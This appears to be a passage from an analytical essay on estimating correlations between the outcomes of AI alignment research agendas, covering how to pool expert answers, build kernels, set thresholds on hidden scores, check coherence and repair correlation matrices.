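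"Difficulty" is too vague to put in a model, but two essays suggest what it might consist of. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a large disagreement over how far evidence from today's systems carries over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across a range of domains. The most optimistic view is that methods that align weaker systems will also align AGI, while the most pessimistic is that their success on weaker systems tells us nothing about whether they will. *Alignment is not solved* argues that many current approaches rely on people being able to read and understand what models produce, and won't work the same way once people can't. Either factor would affect several agendas at once.

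### Other reasons for a split panel

Temperament could produce the same split. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) gave about 125 alignment researchers questionnaires on personality and moral values, and report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the scores predicted the researchers' positions on alignment questions significantly better than chance. This is far from showing that temperament explains most of the disagreement. One of the few correlations they give, between favouring immediate rewards and supporting theoretical work, is only 0.19, and they tested many traits and opinions. But if half the panel gives every agenda a high probability out of habit, the split in the panel's answers is no reason to expect B to succeed if A does.

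The size of φ also depends on which experts the funder invited, even when the agendas are the same. In the example, φ drops to 0.06 with nine optimists to every pessimist, and to zero with optimists alone.

Some experts may disagree only because they understood the questions differently. In the comments on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of agree-or-disagree questions from 2026, one reader wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another had changed an answer considerably after learning what a question meant. Reading "success" leniently or strictly would raise or lower an expert's marginal probabilities for every agenda together, which looks just like a disagreement about difficulty. Written definitions of success remove much of this spread before the answers are pooled.

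### Asking what would change if alignment proved easy

The funder can test these explanations by also asking each expert how likely alignment is to prove easy, and what chance each agenda would have of succeeding if it does and if it doesn't. "Easy" needs a concrete definition, such as that methods that work on 2026 models will keep working on far more capable ones. The table shows three patterns of answers, all consistent with the optimists' 0.5 and the pessimists' 0.1.

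| Optimists' chance for each agenda (easy / hard) | Pessimists' chance for each agenda (easy / hard) | Probability of "easy" (optimists / pessimists) | Pooled φ due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | any | 0 |
| 0.6 / 0 | 0.6 / 0 | 5/6 / 1/6 | 0.43 |

In the top row, the two camps agree about what would happen in each case and disagree only about which case holds, so the funder should keep the 0.19. In the middle row, learning that alignment is easy would change nobody's mind, so something else divides the panel, possibly another common factor such as how much time is left. The funder can repeat the question for that factor.

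The bottom row is perhaps the most realistic, because few people are certain how hard alignment is. An expert who is unsure about difficulty and thinks it matters for every agenda can't consistently call the agendas independent. Once the experts correct this inconsistency, their own covariances average 0.05, their disagreement adds the same 0.04 as before, and φ rises to 0.43.

The practice questions about vaccines are a second test. If the optimists were too hopeful about the vaccine candidates as well, habit probably explains part of their optimism about alignment.

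### Five ways to combine the answers

| Method | Marginal and φ in the example | Advantage | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the distributions | 0.30 and 0.19 | Always gives a possible distribution and keeps the disagreement | Can create links that nobody believes in |
| Average the correlation matrices | 0.30 and 0 | Keeps a φ of zero if all experts agree on it | Discards disagreement about marginals |
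| Multiply the distributions (logarithmic pooling) | 0.25 and 0 | Gives the same result whether experts update before or after pooling | Can override a probability that everyone agrees on |
| Weight experts by Cooke's classical model | Depends on the weights | Rewards demonstrated accuracy | Tests skill on single quantities |
| Weight experts by a dependence score | Depends on the weights | Tests the relevant skill | Needs pairs with known correlations |

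Werner and colleagues note that an average of correlation matrices is always a valid correlation matrix. For yes/no events, however, the averaged correlations may be impossible given the averaged marginal probabilities. Suppose one expert gives two agendas a 0.5 chance of success each and expects them to succeed or fail together (φ = 1), while another gives them chances of 0.01 and 0.9 and thinks they are independent (φ = 0). The average φ is 0.5, but the averaged marginals of 0.255 and 0.70 allow a φ of at most 0.38.

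Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes a root, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the trade-off between this method and averaging. Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before or after the funder combines their views, but averaging does not. In the example, B's probability stays at 0.30 if the experts update on A's success before the funder averages their views, but is 0.43 if the funder averages first and then updates.

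Logarithmic pooling has a different problem, which is that it can change a probability the experts agree on. Suppose two experts both give a 0.6 probability that exactly one of two agendas, A and B, will succeed, and a 0.4 probability that neither will. One expert gives A alone 0.5 and B alone 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. The logarithmic pool then puts the probability that exactly one succeeds at 0.53 instead of 0.6. No formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians reply that a pooled probability doesn't represent anyone's belief and so need not behave like one, but a funder who uses it to make decisions presumably wants it to.

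The other two methods change the weights. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows. They earn weight if their stated probabilities match how often things turn out true and their ranges are narrow. Those who score below a cut-off get none. Werner and colleagues report some indication that this calibration method is not feasible for dependence judgements. A study of rainfall and the earlier air-pollution experiment both found that good judges of single quantities are often not the best judges of dependence.

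The dependence calibration score tests the right skill by measuring how closely an expert's correlation matrix matches a known one, with 1 for a perfect match. In the rainfall study, a pool weighted by such scores did better than individual experts. But the score penalizes errors fairly lightly. If two normally distributed quantities have a true correlation of 0.5, an expert who judges them uncorrelated still scores 0.80. The pairs with known correlations would also have to come from outside alignment.

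Weighting experts equally works reasonably well. Werner and colleagues describe a study by Winkler and Clemen in which averaging the correlations that experts stated directly gave more accurate results as more experts were added. Averaging only the most accurate experts' answers reduced the error considerably more, though the researchers ranked experts by that same kind of error. For agendas, averaging the distributions with equal weights seems the best default, because the funder can still separate the two parts of the covariance afterwards. The funder can then weight experts by performance to see how sensitive the result is to the choice of weights.

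### Who is on the panel

Existing surveys show how strongly recruitment affects who is on a panel. Berg and colleagues at AE Studio recruited almost all the respondents to their survey, published in May 2024, through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Most respondents were under 30. They generally disagreed that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well or that alignment research is on track to succeed. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations of AI systems, and least about theoretical work. AE Studio pursues neglected approaches itself, so it has an interest in finding that coverage is poor, but it released the anonymised data so that others could check the results.

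The respondents accurately predicted one another's views of research directions but misjudged one another's timelines. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. A funder should therefore ask experts for their own views rather than what they think the field believes.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026) covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Attendees also disagreed in their memos about how well alignment is going. The wide spread of estimates suggests that the between-expert part of a pooled covariance could be large, although these estimates are not probabilities for agendas.

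Even this group was selected. One commenter wrote that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, and that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another commenter named five clusters of opinion outside the main one, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented. The organisers agreed that the event had a particular focus, but doubted that its reading list had influenced answers as much as the first commenter implied.

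People invited from outside may also know too little about the agendas to judge how they relate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief, one centered on AI as a controllable tool and the other on AI as an uncontrollable agent. When asked whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, academics averaged 2.9 on a five-point scale of agreement, while safety researchers averaged 1.3. But 63% of the academics had either never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it, so they could hardly judge how its prospects relate to those of control. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

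### How much a large panel knows

Researchers from one community are likely to share some of their errors. Suppose each expert's error has variance a, and the errors of any two experts have covariance c. The average of N experts then has an error variance of

c + (a − c) ÷ N.

Adding experts shrinks only the second term. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes c as a constant loss that a group incurs from correlation. If c is half of a, twenty experts are about as accurate as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never make the group more accurate than two independent experts. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out the extreme case, in which a crowd of identical experts is no more accurate than one.

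Adding experts from different communities therefore reduces error more than adding experts from the same community. If c is 0.6 of a within a community and zero between communities, the error variance of the average answer is 0.63a for twelve experts from one community and 0.5a for two experts from different communities. If some communities have more experts on the panel than others, a funder can average within each community first and then across communities, although this gives a small group's idiosyncrasies a lot of weight.

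Nobody can measure c for alignment researchers without outcomes to compare their answers with, but there is reason to think it is not small. In written comments, respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey described the field as insular and overly influenced by a few thought leaders, according to the survey team's summary, which drew partly on a language model's synthesis.

Shared errors also distort the pooled covariance. If everyone on the panel has adopted the same view of how hard alignment is, their marginal probabilities will be close together and the between-expert part of the covariance will be near zero. The funder would then see little correlation between agendas because the panel had failed to represent real uncertainty about that difficulty.

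### Advocates

The people who know most about an agenda usually work on it. They have reasons to think well of it, since they chose it, their careers depend on it, and they may receive the grant. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written key papers in the areas their survey covered, and 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but one would also expect it from people rating their own fields. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether respondents rated their own fields more favorably.

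When experts favour the agendas they work on, pooling their estimates can make those agendas look like better hedges than they are. Suppose half the panel works on interpretability and gives it a 0.5 probability of success and oversight 0.1, while the other half works on oversight and gives the reverse. Every expert thinks the two are independent. The pooled marginals are again 0.3, but each expert's joint probability is now 0.05, so the pooled joint probability is also 0.05. The covariance is therefore 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, and φ is −0.19. In the pooled estimate, success for interpretability makes success for oversight less likely, even though no expert believes this.

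Excluding advocates would lose the best knowledge of what could make an agenda fail. The funder can record which agendas each expert works on and pool the answers twice, once using everyone's answers and once taking each agenda's marginal probabilities only from people who don't work on it. Advocates' written reasons are useful in both versions.

### What to report

Werner and colleagues found that more than a third of published case studies on eliciting dependence did not describe how they combined the experts' answers. A reader needs each expert's matrix, the pooled matrix, and the split of every pooled covariance into its within-expert and between-expert parts. The table gives the corresponding values for one pair of agendas, interpretability and oversight, with three experts and illustrative numbers.

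| | Interpretability | Oversight | Both | Covariance | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Expert 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| Pool | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.078 | 0.038 | 0.24 |

The experts' own covariances average 0.027, and the covariance of their marginals adds 0.012 (the two don't sum exactly to the total because of rounding). The pooled φ of 0.24 is higher than any single expert's. If the follow-up questions show that the three disagree about difficulty, the funder should use 0.24. If they disagree out of habit, dropping the covariance of their marginals leaves 0.17. If the funder can't tell, carrying both figures forward is more honest than picking one.

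Seeing each expert's matrix also helps the funder decide how much weight to give that expert. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a hypothetical man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. Their full answers also cover whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and anyone who saw them would give one professor all the weight. Someone who averaged only the answers about residence would not know to do this. Similarly, if an alignment expert's full answers implied that control is useless unless agent foundations succeeds, that would suggest the expert had misread a definition.

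## Building a kernel and making the matrix coherent

Even after pooling, a funder with a long list of agendas will probably have an incomplete matrix. If experts judge 30 of the 190 pairs among twenty agendas, 160 entries are missing, and the 30 answers may contradict one another. A kernel can fill in the missing entries from descriptions of the agendas, and a few checks will find the contradictions.

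### What a kernel adds to a list of pairs

The common-cause formula for covariance, p(X) × p(Y) × (1/s − 1), is already a kernel. It uses each agenda's description, which consists of the assumptions the agenda needs and its chance of success if they all hold. Suppose the funder adds chain-of-thought monitoring, which searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In this illustration, it needs A1 (advanced AI resembles today's networks) and A2 (models do not hide their aims), and has a 0.75 chance of success if both hold. Its marginal probability of success is then 0.36. Its covariance under the formula is 0.075 with interpretability, 0.079 with oversight, 0.035 with control and zero with agent foundations, so nobody has to judge the four new pairs.

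A well-chosen kernel also keeps the matrix valid. A covariance matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of agendas has a negative variance. People who guess covariances one pair at a time can easily break this rule without noticing. The common-cause kernel always satisfies it, however many agendas the funder adds, because it calculates every covariance from the same joint distribution.

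The simplest kernel returns the same number for every pair. *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases*, a case study of a portfolio of eight drugs, sets the correlation between the successes of any two drugs in the same phase at 0.2. Such a kernel requires only one judgement, but it cannot show which agenda would best hedge the ones a funder already supports.

A richer kernel comes from venture capital. *Beyond Picking Winners* (2026) gives each investment a hidden score Z and calculates the covariance of two scores from the investments' attributes:

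Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = α₀² + eᵢᵀ Σ eⱼ.

The first term, α₀², is the same for every pair, so it represents whatever affects all investments. The vector eᵢ describes investment i, and Σ is a matrix of covariances between attributes of founders, places and markets. For alignment, α₀² could represent the general difficulty of the problem, and the attributes could include whether an agenda needs access to a model's internal activity or relies on human judges. The resulting matrix is positive semidefinite whenever Σ is.

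With six attributes that do not interact, this kernel has one weight for each attribute and one for the common term, or seven in total. A funder could fit these weights to the 30 pairs that experts judged, then use them to calculate the other 160. Allowing every attribute to interact with every other would raise the total to 22 weights, which is a lot to fit to 30 rough judgements.

### Hidden scores and thresholds

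The venture model's formula applies to scores that vary by degree, but success is a yes/no event. The usual way to connect them is to give each agenda a hidden score that follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and to count the agenda as successful if its score passes a threshold. The funder sets each threshold to match the agenda's marginal probability. An agenda with a 0.5 chance has its threshold at the average score, and one with a 0.05 chance has it 1.64 standard deviations higher. The kernel supplies the correlation r between each pair of scores. (If an agenda's attributes explain less than its full variance of 1, an independent part of its own makes up the rest.)

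For two agendas with marginals of 0.5, the chance that both scores pass their thresholds is

joint probability = 1/4 + arcsin(r) ÷ 2π.

If r is 0.5, arcsin(r) is π/6 and the joint probability is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives a φ of 1/3. As in the earlier example of correlated progress, φ is smaller for less likely agendas, and is 0.29 if both marginals are 0.2.

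Using φ itself as the hidden correlation is therefore a mistake, as Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026) explain in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*. If a funder wants a φ of 1/3 between two agendas with marginals of 0.5 and enters 1/3 as r, they will get a φ of only 0.22. They instead have to search for the r that produces the φ they want. Only one value of r does, because the joint probability always rises with r. In the running example, the φ of 0.43 between oversight and control needs a hidden correlation of 0.69. The other three linked pairs need 0.46 (interpretability and oversight), 0.28 (interpretability and agent foundations) and 0.17 (interpretability and control).

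Analysts of corporate debt use the same model, assuming that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. *Implications of Correlated Default For Portfolio Allocation To Corporate Bonds* calls the choice of the normal form "common but somewhat arbitrary" and says that in principle one should choose the form by comparing it with data. Alignment has no such data, and the choice affects the estimate. For the three uncorrelated agendas in the first section, the chance of at least one success could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.72. In the hidden-score model, uncorrelated scores are independent, so the chance is always 0.66, although nobody has given a reason for preferring that figure.

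### Four sources of similarity

Many kernels start from how similar two agendas are. The possible sources measure quite different things.

**Shared tags.** The Jaccard similarity of two agendas is the number of tags they share divided by the number of tags that either has. This is the measure of overlap applied earlier to Dung and Mai's failure modes. If we put all the tags in a random order and label each agenda with the first of its own tags, the chance that two agendas get the same label is their Jaccard similarity. For any one ordering, the matrix with a 1 for every matching pair and a 0 for every other pair is positive semidefinite. The Jaccard matrix is the average of these matrices over all orderings, so it is always positive semidefinite too.

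Tag similarity reflects what the tagger thought was important. It also treats agendas with the same tags as identical. In Dung and Mai's table, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share all six of their failure modes, so their similarity is 1. If a funder used this as the hidden correlation and gave both agendas the same probability of success, the two would always succeed or fail together in the model. The funder can avoid this by multiplying every similarity between different agendas by, say, 0.8 and leaving the diagonal at 1. The matrix remains valid, and each agenda's outcome then depends partly on factors it doesn't share with the others.

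**Shared methods and data.** Drug development offers some evidence that this kind of similarity matters. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) finds that drug programmes increasingly cluster around the same biological targets, and that this makes their approval outcomes more correlated. *Valuing R&D Projects in a Portfolio* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2007) had earlier suggested a drug's mechanism of action as a possible basis for correlations. It assumed that trials were independent because its data couldn't show the correlations, and it described estimating such correlations as challenging and poorly understood even with data.

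For alignment agendas, the equivalent would be a shared technique or shared test models. If two agendas have shown results only on the same few models, and those models turn out to be unrepresentative, both sets of results lose their value. Such overlap comes closer to explaining joint failure than most shared tags do, although two teams can use the same tool for purposes that succeed or fail separately.

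An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues embedded the titles and abstracts of alignment research and sorted them into five clusters. The embeddings also reflected when and where a text had appeared. Different researchers dominated different clusters even though the embeddings did not include names, so text similarity partly reflects authorship.

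Later projects have used text clusters alongside human reading. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorted abstracts from the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing, into 20 clusters. Its annotators also read 790 titles and abstracts, judged 497 of the papers to be about alignment, and wrote their own labels for what AI was meant to be aligned with in each paper. The Shallow Review's team tried automated clustering for its 2025 edition, but according to its *Methodology* page the result "wasn't very good", and the team was still considering specialised embeddings.

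Even a perfect embedding would measure how similar two agendas' subject matter is, rather than whether they succeed together. A proof that no oversight method can work would use much the same vocabulary as a paper proposing one, but if the proof is correct, the proposed method fails. Embeddings also miss assumptions that researchers take for granted and leave out of their papers. Interpretability and agent foundations both need enough time to finish, but their papers have little wording in common, and few are likely to discuss whether there will be enough time.

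**Shared authors.** *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) links papers that share authors, on the grounds that co-authorship shows collaboration and engagement with a colleague's research agenda more directly than citation does. Agendas with the same authors might share blind spots, or lose the same people if one laboratory closed. But shared authorship is weak evidence of whether the agendas depend on the same facts about AI. A second network in the study links co-authors but leaves out anyone with only one paper, which removes 78% of the authors. A measure built this way could miss much of the work on a new agenda.

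Analysts sometimes borrow correlations from another setting. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) estimated correlations between groups of start-ups, such as AI, healthcare and Californian companies, using monthly returns on public shares from 2020 to 2025, because comprehensive data on venture outcomes are not public. Shares and start-ups face some of the same markets, but there is no obvious equivalent for alignment agendas.

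### Where similarity and correlation part

In the running example, ranking the linked pairs of agendas by the Jaccard similarity of their assumption lists gives the same order as ranking them by φ, at least initially.

| Pair | Jaccard similarity | φ if A1 has a 0.8 chance of holding | φ if A1 has a 0.99 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Interpretability and oversight | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
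| Interpretability and agent foundations | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Interpretability and control | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Using these similarities as hidden correlations would give φ values of 0.41, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.14, which are close to those in the third column. But the agreement depends on the probabilities chosen for the example. If the funder becomes 99% sure that advanced AI will resemble today's networks, interpretability and control still share A1, so their similarity is still 0.25. The Jaccard kernel would then give them a φ of 0.15, when the correct value is 0.005.

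Only assumptions that are both shared and in doubt create correlation. Two agendas can have a lot in common, such as the programming language their researchers use, without being more likely to fail together.

A partial remedy is to weight each assumption by −ln(q), where q is its probability of holding, and divide the total weight of the shared assumptions by the total weight of all the assumptions either agenda needs. Near-certain assumptions then have almost no weight, and the similarity between interpretability and control falls from 0.12 to 0.006 when the probability of A1 rises to 0.99. But with A1 at 0.8, this measure rates interpretability as more similar to agent foundations (0.49) than to oversight (0.38), while φ ranks them in the opposite order. The measure ignores the many other reasons agent foundations might fail. Once a funder has written down the assumptions and their probabilities,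 the common-cause formula makes better use of them than any similarity score.

Similarity kernels also have trouble with agendas that prepare for different worlds. Jaccard similarity and the popular kernels that decline with the distance between two descriptions cannot fall below zero, so they can represent two agendas as unrelated but not as negatively correlated. Yet control and the agenda for brain-like AI had a φ of −0.26 when they needed opposite answers to A1.

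Signed attributes can represent negative correlations. Suppose a hidden factor stands for how closely advanced AI resembles today's networks, and control's score contains 0.6 times that factor while the brain-like agenda's score contains −0.6 times it. If the two scores share nothing else, their hidden correlation is −0.36. The venture capital kernel can also produce negative values if some entries in Σ or in the descriptions are negative enough to outweigh the common term.

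### Checking that the numbers fit together

Whether the entries come from experts or a kernel, the funder should check that they are coherent, meaning that some joint distribution has all the stated marginals and correlations.

The quickest check takes one pair at a time. If A is the less likely of two agendas, the joint probability can't exceed p(A), so

highest possible φ = √[odds(A) ÷ odds(B)].

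For marginals of 0.1 and 0.4, the odds are 0.11 and 0.67, so φ can range from −0.27 to 0.41. An expert who gives a φ of 0.5 for such a pair has to change either that answer or a marginal.

Pairs also constrain each other. Suppose the hidden scores of A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with the score of B, and let c be the correlation between A and C. The variance of Z(A) + Z(C) − 1.6 × Z(B) is

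1 + 1 + 2.56 + 2c − 2.56 − 2.56 = 2c − 0.56.

A variance can't be negative, so c must be at least 0.28. For a whole matrix, a computer checks every such weighted sum at once by calculating the eigenvalues, which are the variances of a particular set of these sums. The matrix is positive semidefinite if no eigenvalue is negative.

The same rule limits how much hedging is possible in a long list. When all n scores have the same correlation ξ, as the bond paper notes, one eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)ξ and the others are 1 − ξ. Three agendas can therefore all have hidden correlations of −0.5 with each other, but for twenty agendas the limit is −0.05. (This limit also applies to the average correlation when the correlations differ.)

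For yes/no events, a correlation matrix can be positive semidefinite and still be impossible. Suppose three agendas each have a 0.5 chance of success and every pair has a φ of −0.4. The eigenvalues are 0.2, 1.4 and 1.4, so the matrix is positive semidefinite, but no joint distribution has these values. Each agenda either succeeds or fails, so at least two of the three must have the same outcome, and the expected number of matching pairs must be at least 1. Two agendas with marginals of 0.5 match with probability (1 + φ) ÷ 2, which is 0.3 here, so the expected number would be only 0.9. With these marginals, the lowest φ that all three pairs can have is −1/3.

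Positive correlations have the same problem. If A and B have a φ of 0.8 and marginals of 0.5, they differ in 10% of cases. If B and C also differ in 10%, then A and C can differ in at most 20%, so their φ must be at least 0.6. A φ as low as 0.28 would still pass the eigenvalue test.

Wong and Ben Chaouch give a complete test for yes/no events. It treats the probability of every combination of successes and failures as an unknown and asks a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find values that satisfy these conditions:

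- no probability is negative, and all of them add up to 1;
- each agenda's successes add up to its marginal probability;
- each pair's joint successes add up to the joint probability that φ implies.

Four agendas have 16 combinations and 11 equations, which a laptop solves instantly. Twenty agendas have about a million combinations and 211 equations, and each additional agenda doubles the number of combinations. The programme either returns a distribution with the required values or proves that none exists. Usually many distributions have those values, so the funder should not rely on the returned one for, say, the probability that all four agendas succeed.

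If the experts' answers are incoherent, there is always an argument like the one about matching pairs. Some total of single and joint successes can't fall below a certain number in any outcome, but the experts' answers give it a lower expected value. Finding that total shows which answers clash.

The hidden-score model may be unable to reproduce answers that pass the full test. Suppose three agendas each have a 0.3 chance of success, and each can succeed only in a different world, at most one of which will arrive. No two can succeed together, so each pair has a φ of −0.43. These answers are coherent because the three chances add up to 0.9, which is less than 1. But two scores never pass their thresholds together only if their hidden correlation is −1, and three scores cannot all be opposites of each other. A funder with such agendas should use the distribution from the linear programme or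 model the three worlds explicitly.

### Repairing a matrix

The funder can't use an incoherent matrix without changing it first. The standard automatic repair replaces it with the nearest correlation matrix, which Portfolio Optimizer's *Computing the Nearest Correlation Matrix* defines as the closest valid matrix by a chosen measure of distance. A common measure is the sum of the squared changes to the entries.

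*A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer* (Chaudhuri, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used this repair on a research portfolio. Physicians rated the correlation between each of the 300 pairs of 25 drug projects as low, low–medium, medium–high or high. The researchers converted these ratings to correlations of 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90, then replaced the matrix with the nearest positive definite one (a slightly stricter condition that also rules out zero variances). In their simulation of early-stage projects, each with a 12.6% chance of success, all 25 failed 17% of the time. If the projects were independent, all 25 would fail about 3% of the time.

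A scale like this can easily produce contradictions. If A and B are rated "high", B and C "high", and A and C "low", the correlations are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10, but the first two require the third to be at least 0.62. The table shows how different repairs change these three numbers. The last column treats them as hidden correlations and assumes, for illustration, that each project has a 0.5 chance of success.

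| Repair | A and B | B and C | A and C | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | impossible matrix |
| Nearest correlation matrix | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Shrinkage towards a one-factor matrix | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Expert withdraws the "low" rating | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the experts' matrix and a simpler valid one, such as a one-factor matrix. In a one-factor matrix, a single common cause links all the agendas, and the correlation of each pair is the product of the two agendas' dependence on that cause. Here the one-factor matrix has 0.63 for every pair, the average of the three ratings. It needs a weight of at least 36% for the result to be valid. This method suits a funder who believes that general difficulty explains most of the links between agendas. However, it moves every correlation towards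 the one-factor value, including those of pairs whose ratings were not part of any contradiction.

Neither automatic method can detect which rating was wrong. The nearest correlation matrix mainly lowers the two high correlations, so if the expert's mistake was the "low" rating, the repair moves two correct answers away from the truth and barely corrects the wrong one. The repaired matrix then overstates the chance of at least one success by eight percentage points. A weighted version can limit changes to the answers the experts were surest of, but it requires a record of how sure they were about each answer.

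Going back to the experts takes longer but is usually better. The funder can show them the three clashing answers and ask how B can be so closely linked to both A and C when A and C are not closely linked to each other. The experts may have been thinking of one link between A and B and a different one between B and C, and overstated both. They may have overlooked something that A and C both depend on. Or someone may have read a definition of success differently for different pairs.

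A silent repair loses this information and leaves the funder with correlations that no expert gave. It can also create false confidence. The three correlations of −0.4 already form a positive semidefinite matrix, so an automatic repair leaves them unchanged, even though no three yes/no events, each with probability 0.5, can have those correlations. The funder should therefore run the linear programme before and after any repair, and publish the original matrix next to the repaired one with the largest changes marked.

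Many contradictions disappear if experts give ranges instead of exact values. Wong and Ben Chaouch note that their programme can accept ranges for the joint probabilities. If an expert's ranges contain at least one coherent set of answers, the answers may not need repair.

### Priors over correlation matrices

Another approach is to treat the whole matrix as uncertain. The funder starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all valid matrices, and treats each expert's answers as noisy measurements of the true matrix. Bayes' rule then gives an updated distribution that contains only positive semidefinite matrices, so no separate repair is needed. This distribution also shows how uncertain each entry remains. However, the prior can strongly influence the result because the experts' answers are few and rough.

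Statisticians often use the LKJ prior (named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe) for correlation matrices. It gives a matrix R a probability density proportional to det(R)^(η − 1). The determinant, det(R), is 1 if no agendas are correlated and falls to zero as they become redundant. With η = 1, all valid matrices are equally probable, and a larger η favours weak correlations.

The even-handed setting still makes positive and negative correlations equally likely for every pair, which is a poor fit for a field whose agendas face common difficulties. It also makes strong correlations less likely in longer lists, because they are harder to combine into a coherent matrix. When η is 1, the standard deviation of each correlation is 1 ÷ √(n + 1), or 0.45 for four agendas and 0.22 for twenty. A funder who splits four families into twenty agendas would therefore assume weaker links without any evidence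 that they are weaker.

The inverse-Wishart prior covers covariance matrices instead. Its advantage is that the funder can centre it on any valid matrix, including one from a kernel, so that the experts' answers correct the kernel where they disagree with it. But a single number controls how closely the prior keeps every entry to that centre, so the funder can't use it to encode confidence about oversight and control together with ignorance about agent foundations. Under this prior, matrices with large variances also tend to have correlations near −1 or 1. Hidden scores all have a variance of 1, so the funder has to rescale each matrix before using it, and should then check what the prior implies for φ.

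## Whether the matrix can be specified without circularity

Every method so far depends on someone's view of what an agenda needs in order to succeed. A critic can object that alignment researchers are still trying to find this out, and that a funder would therefore have to fill in the matrix by assuming answers the research has yet to provide.

Most sciences can get out of this problem by running experiments, but alignment lacks that option. As *Disagreements about Alignment* explains, rival scientific theories usually predict different results for some experiment. Nobody has an AGI system on which to test alignment strategies, and developers may have to get the first one right. In the worst case, researchers will never have experimental evidence about some assumptions, such as whether interpretability still works on systems more capable than people.

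However, the matrix requires less knowledge than the critic supposes. A funder who doesn't know whether models will hide their aims can still see that a method that relies on models being honest would fail if they did. The matrix needs conditional statements like this one and a probability for each condition.

The objection still applies where the "if" statement is itself an open research question. The running example marks interpretability as needing A2 (models do not hide their aims). But interpretability researchers hope to detect hidden aims, and if they can, interpretability does not need A2. Dung and Mai mark representation engineering as prone to early deception, but allow that sufficiently advanced knowledge of a model's mechanisms might expose the deception. If the funder removes interpretability's A2 mark and keeps the marginals the same, φ between interpretability and oversight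 falls from 0.27 to 0.06.

The matrix can become circular through the choice of features, the taxonomy, the people who supply the numbers, the reuse of evidence, or the measurement of success, each of which has a different remedy.

### Features that embody a theory

Which agendas look alike depends on what someone expects to go wrong. In Dung and Mai's table, early deception threatens RLHF and representation engineering but not debate. Extreme or sudden capability gains threaten RLHF and debate but not representation engineering. Someone who thinks deception will determine the outcome therefore groups RLHF with representation engineering, and someone who worries about such capability gains groups it with debate.

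Counting all the failure modes does not settle the matter, because the count depends on how finely someone divides them. Across all seven failure modes, RLHF has a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 with debate and 0.40 with representation engineering. Suppose a researcher who cares about deception splits the deception column into three, for training, testing and use, and copies the original marks into each. The similarities become 0.50 and 0.57, which reverses the order without any new information about the techniques.

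In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general argument that two things are alike only in chosen respects. At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. They will disagree about which bags are most alike without any of them being wrong.

Goodman also shows that counting shared properties cannot replace the choice. If every possible group of things counts as a property, any two things share equally many. Four agendas, for example, form 15 groups, and each pair appears together in exactly four. Counts can differ only if someone has listed some properties and left out others. Weighting the properties by importance does not help much, because importance is, in Goodman's words, "a highly volatile matter".

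Biologists encountered this problem in practice. *Similarity* (2010), a blog post on the philosophy of classification, describes how numerical taxonomists in the 1960s and 1970s used computers to look for groupings of organisms that did not depend on theory. They found too many, because different choices of components gave different groups. They also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong to the same group. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists used anything from 90% to 99%. The post argues that similarity supports inferences about history only where there is causal inheritance.

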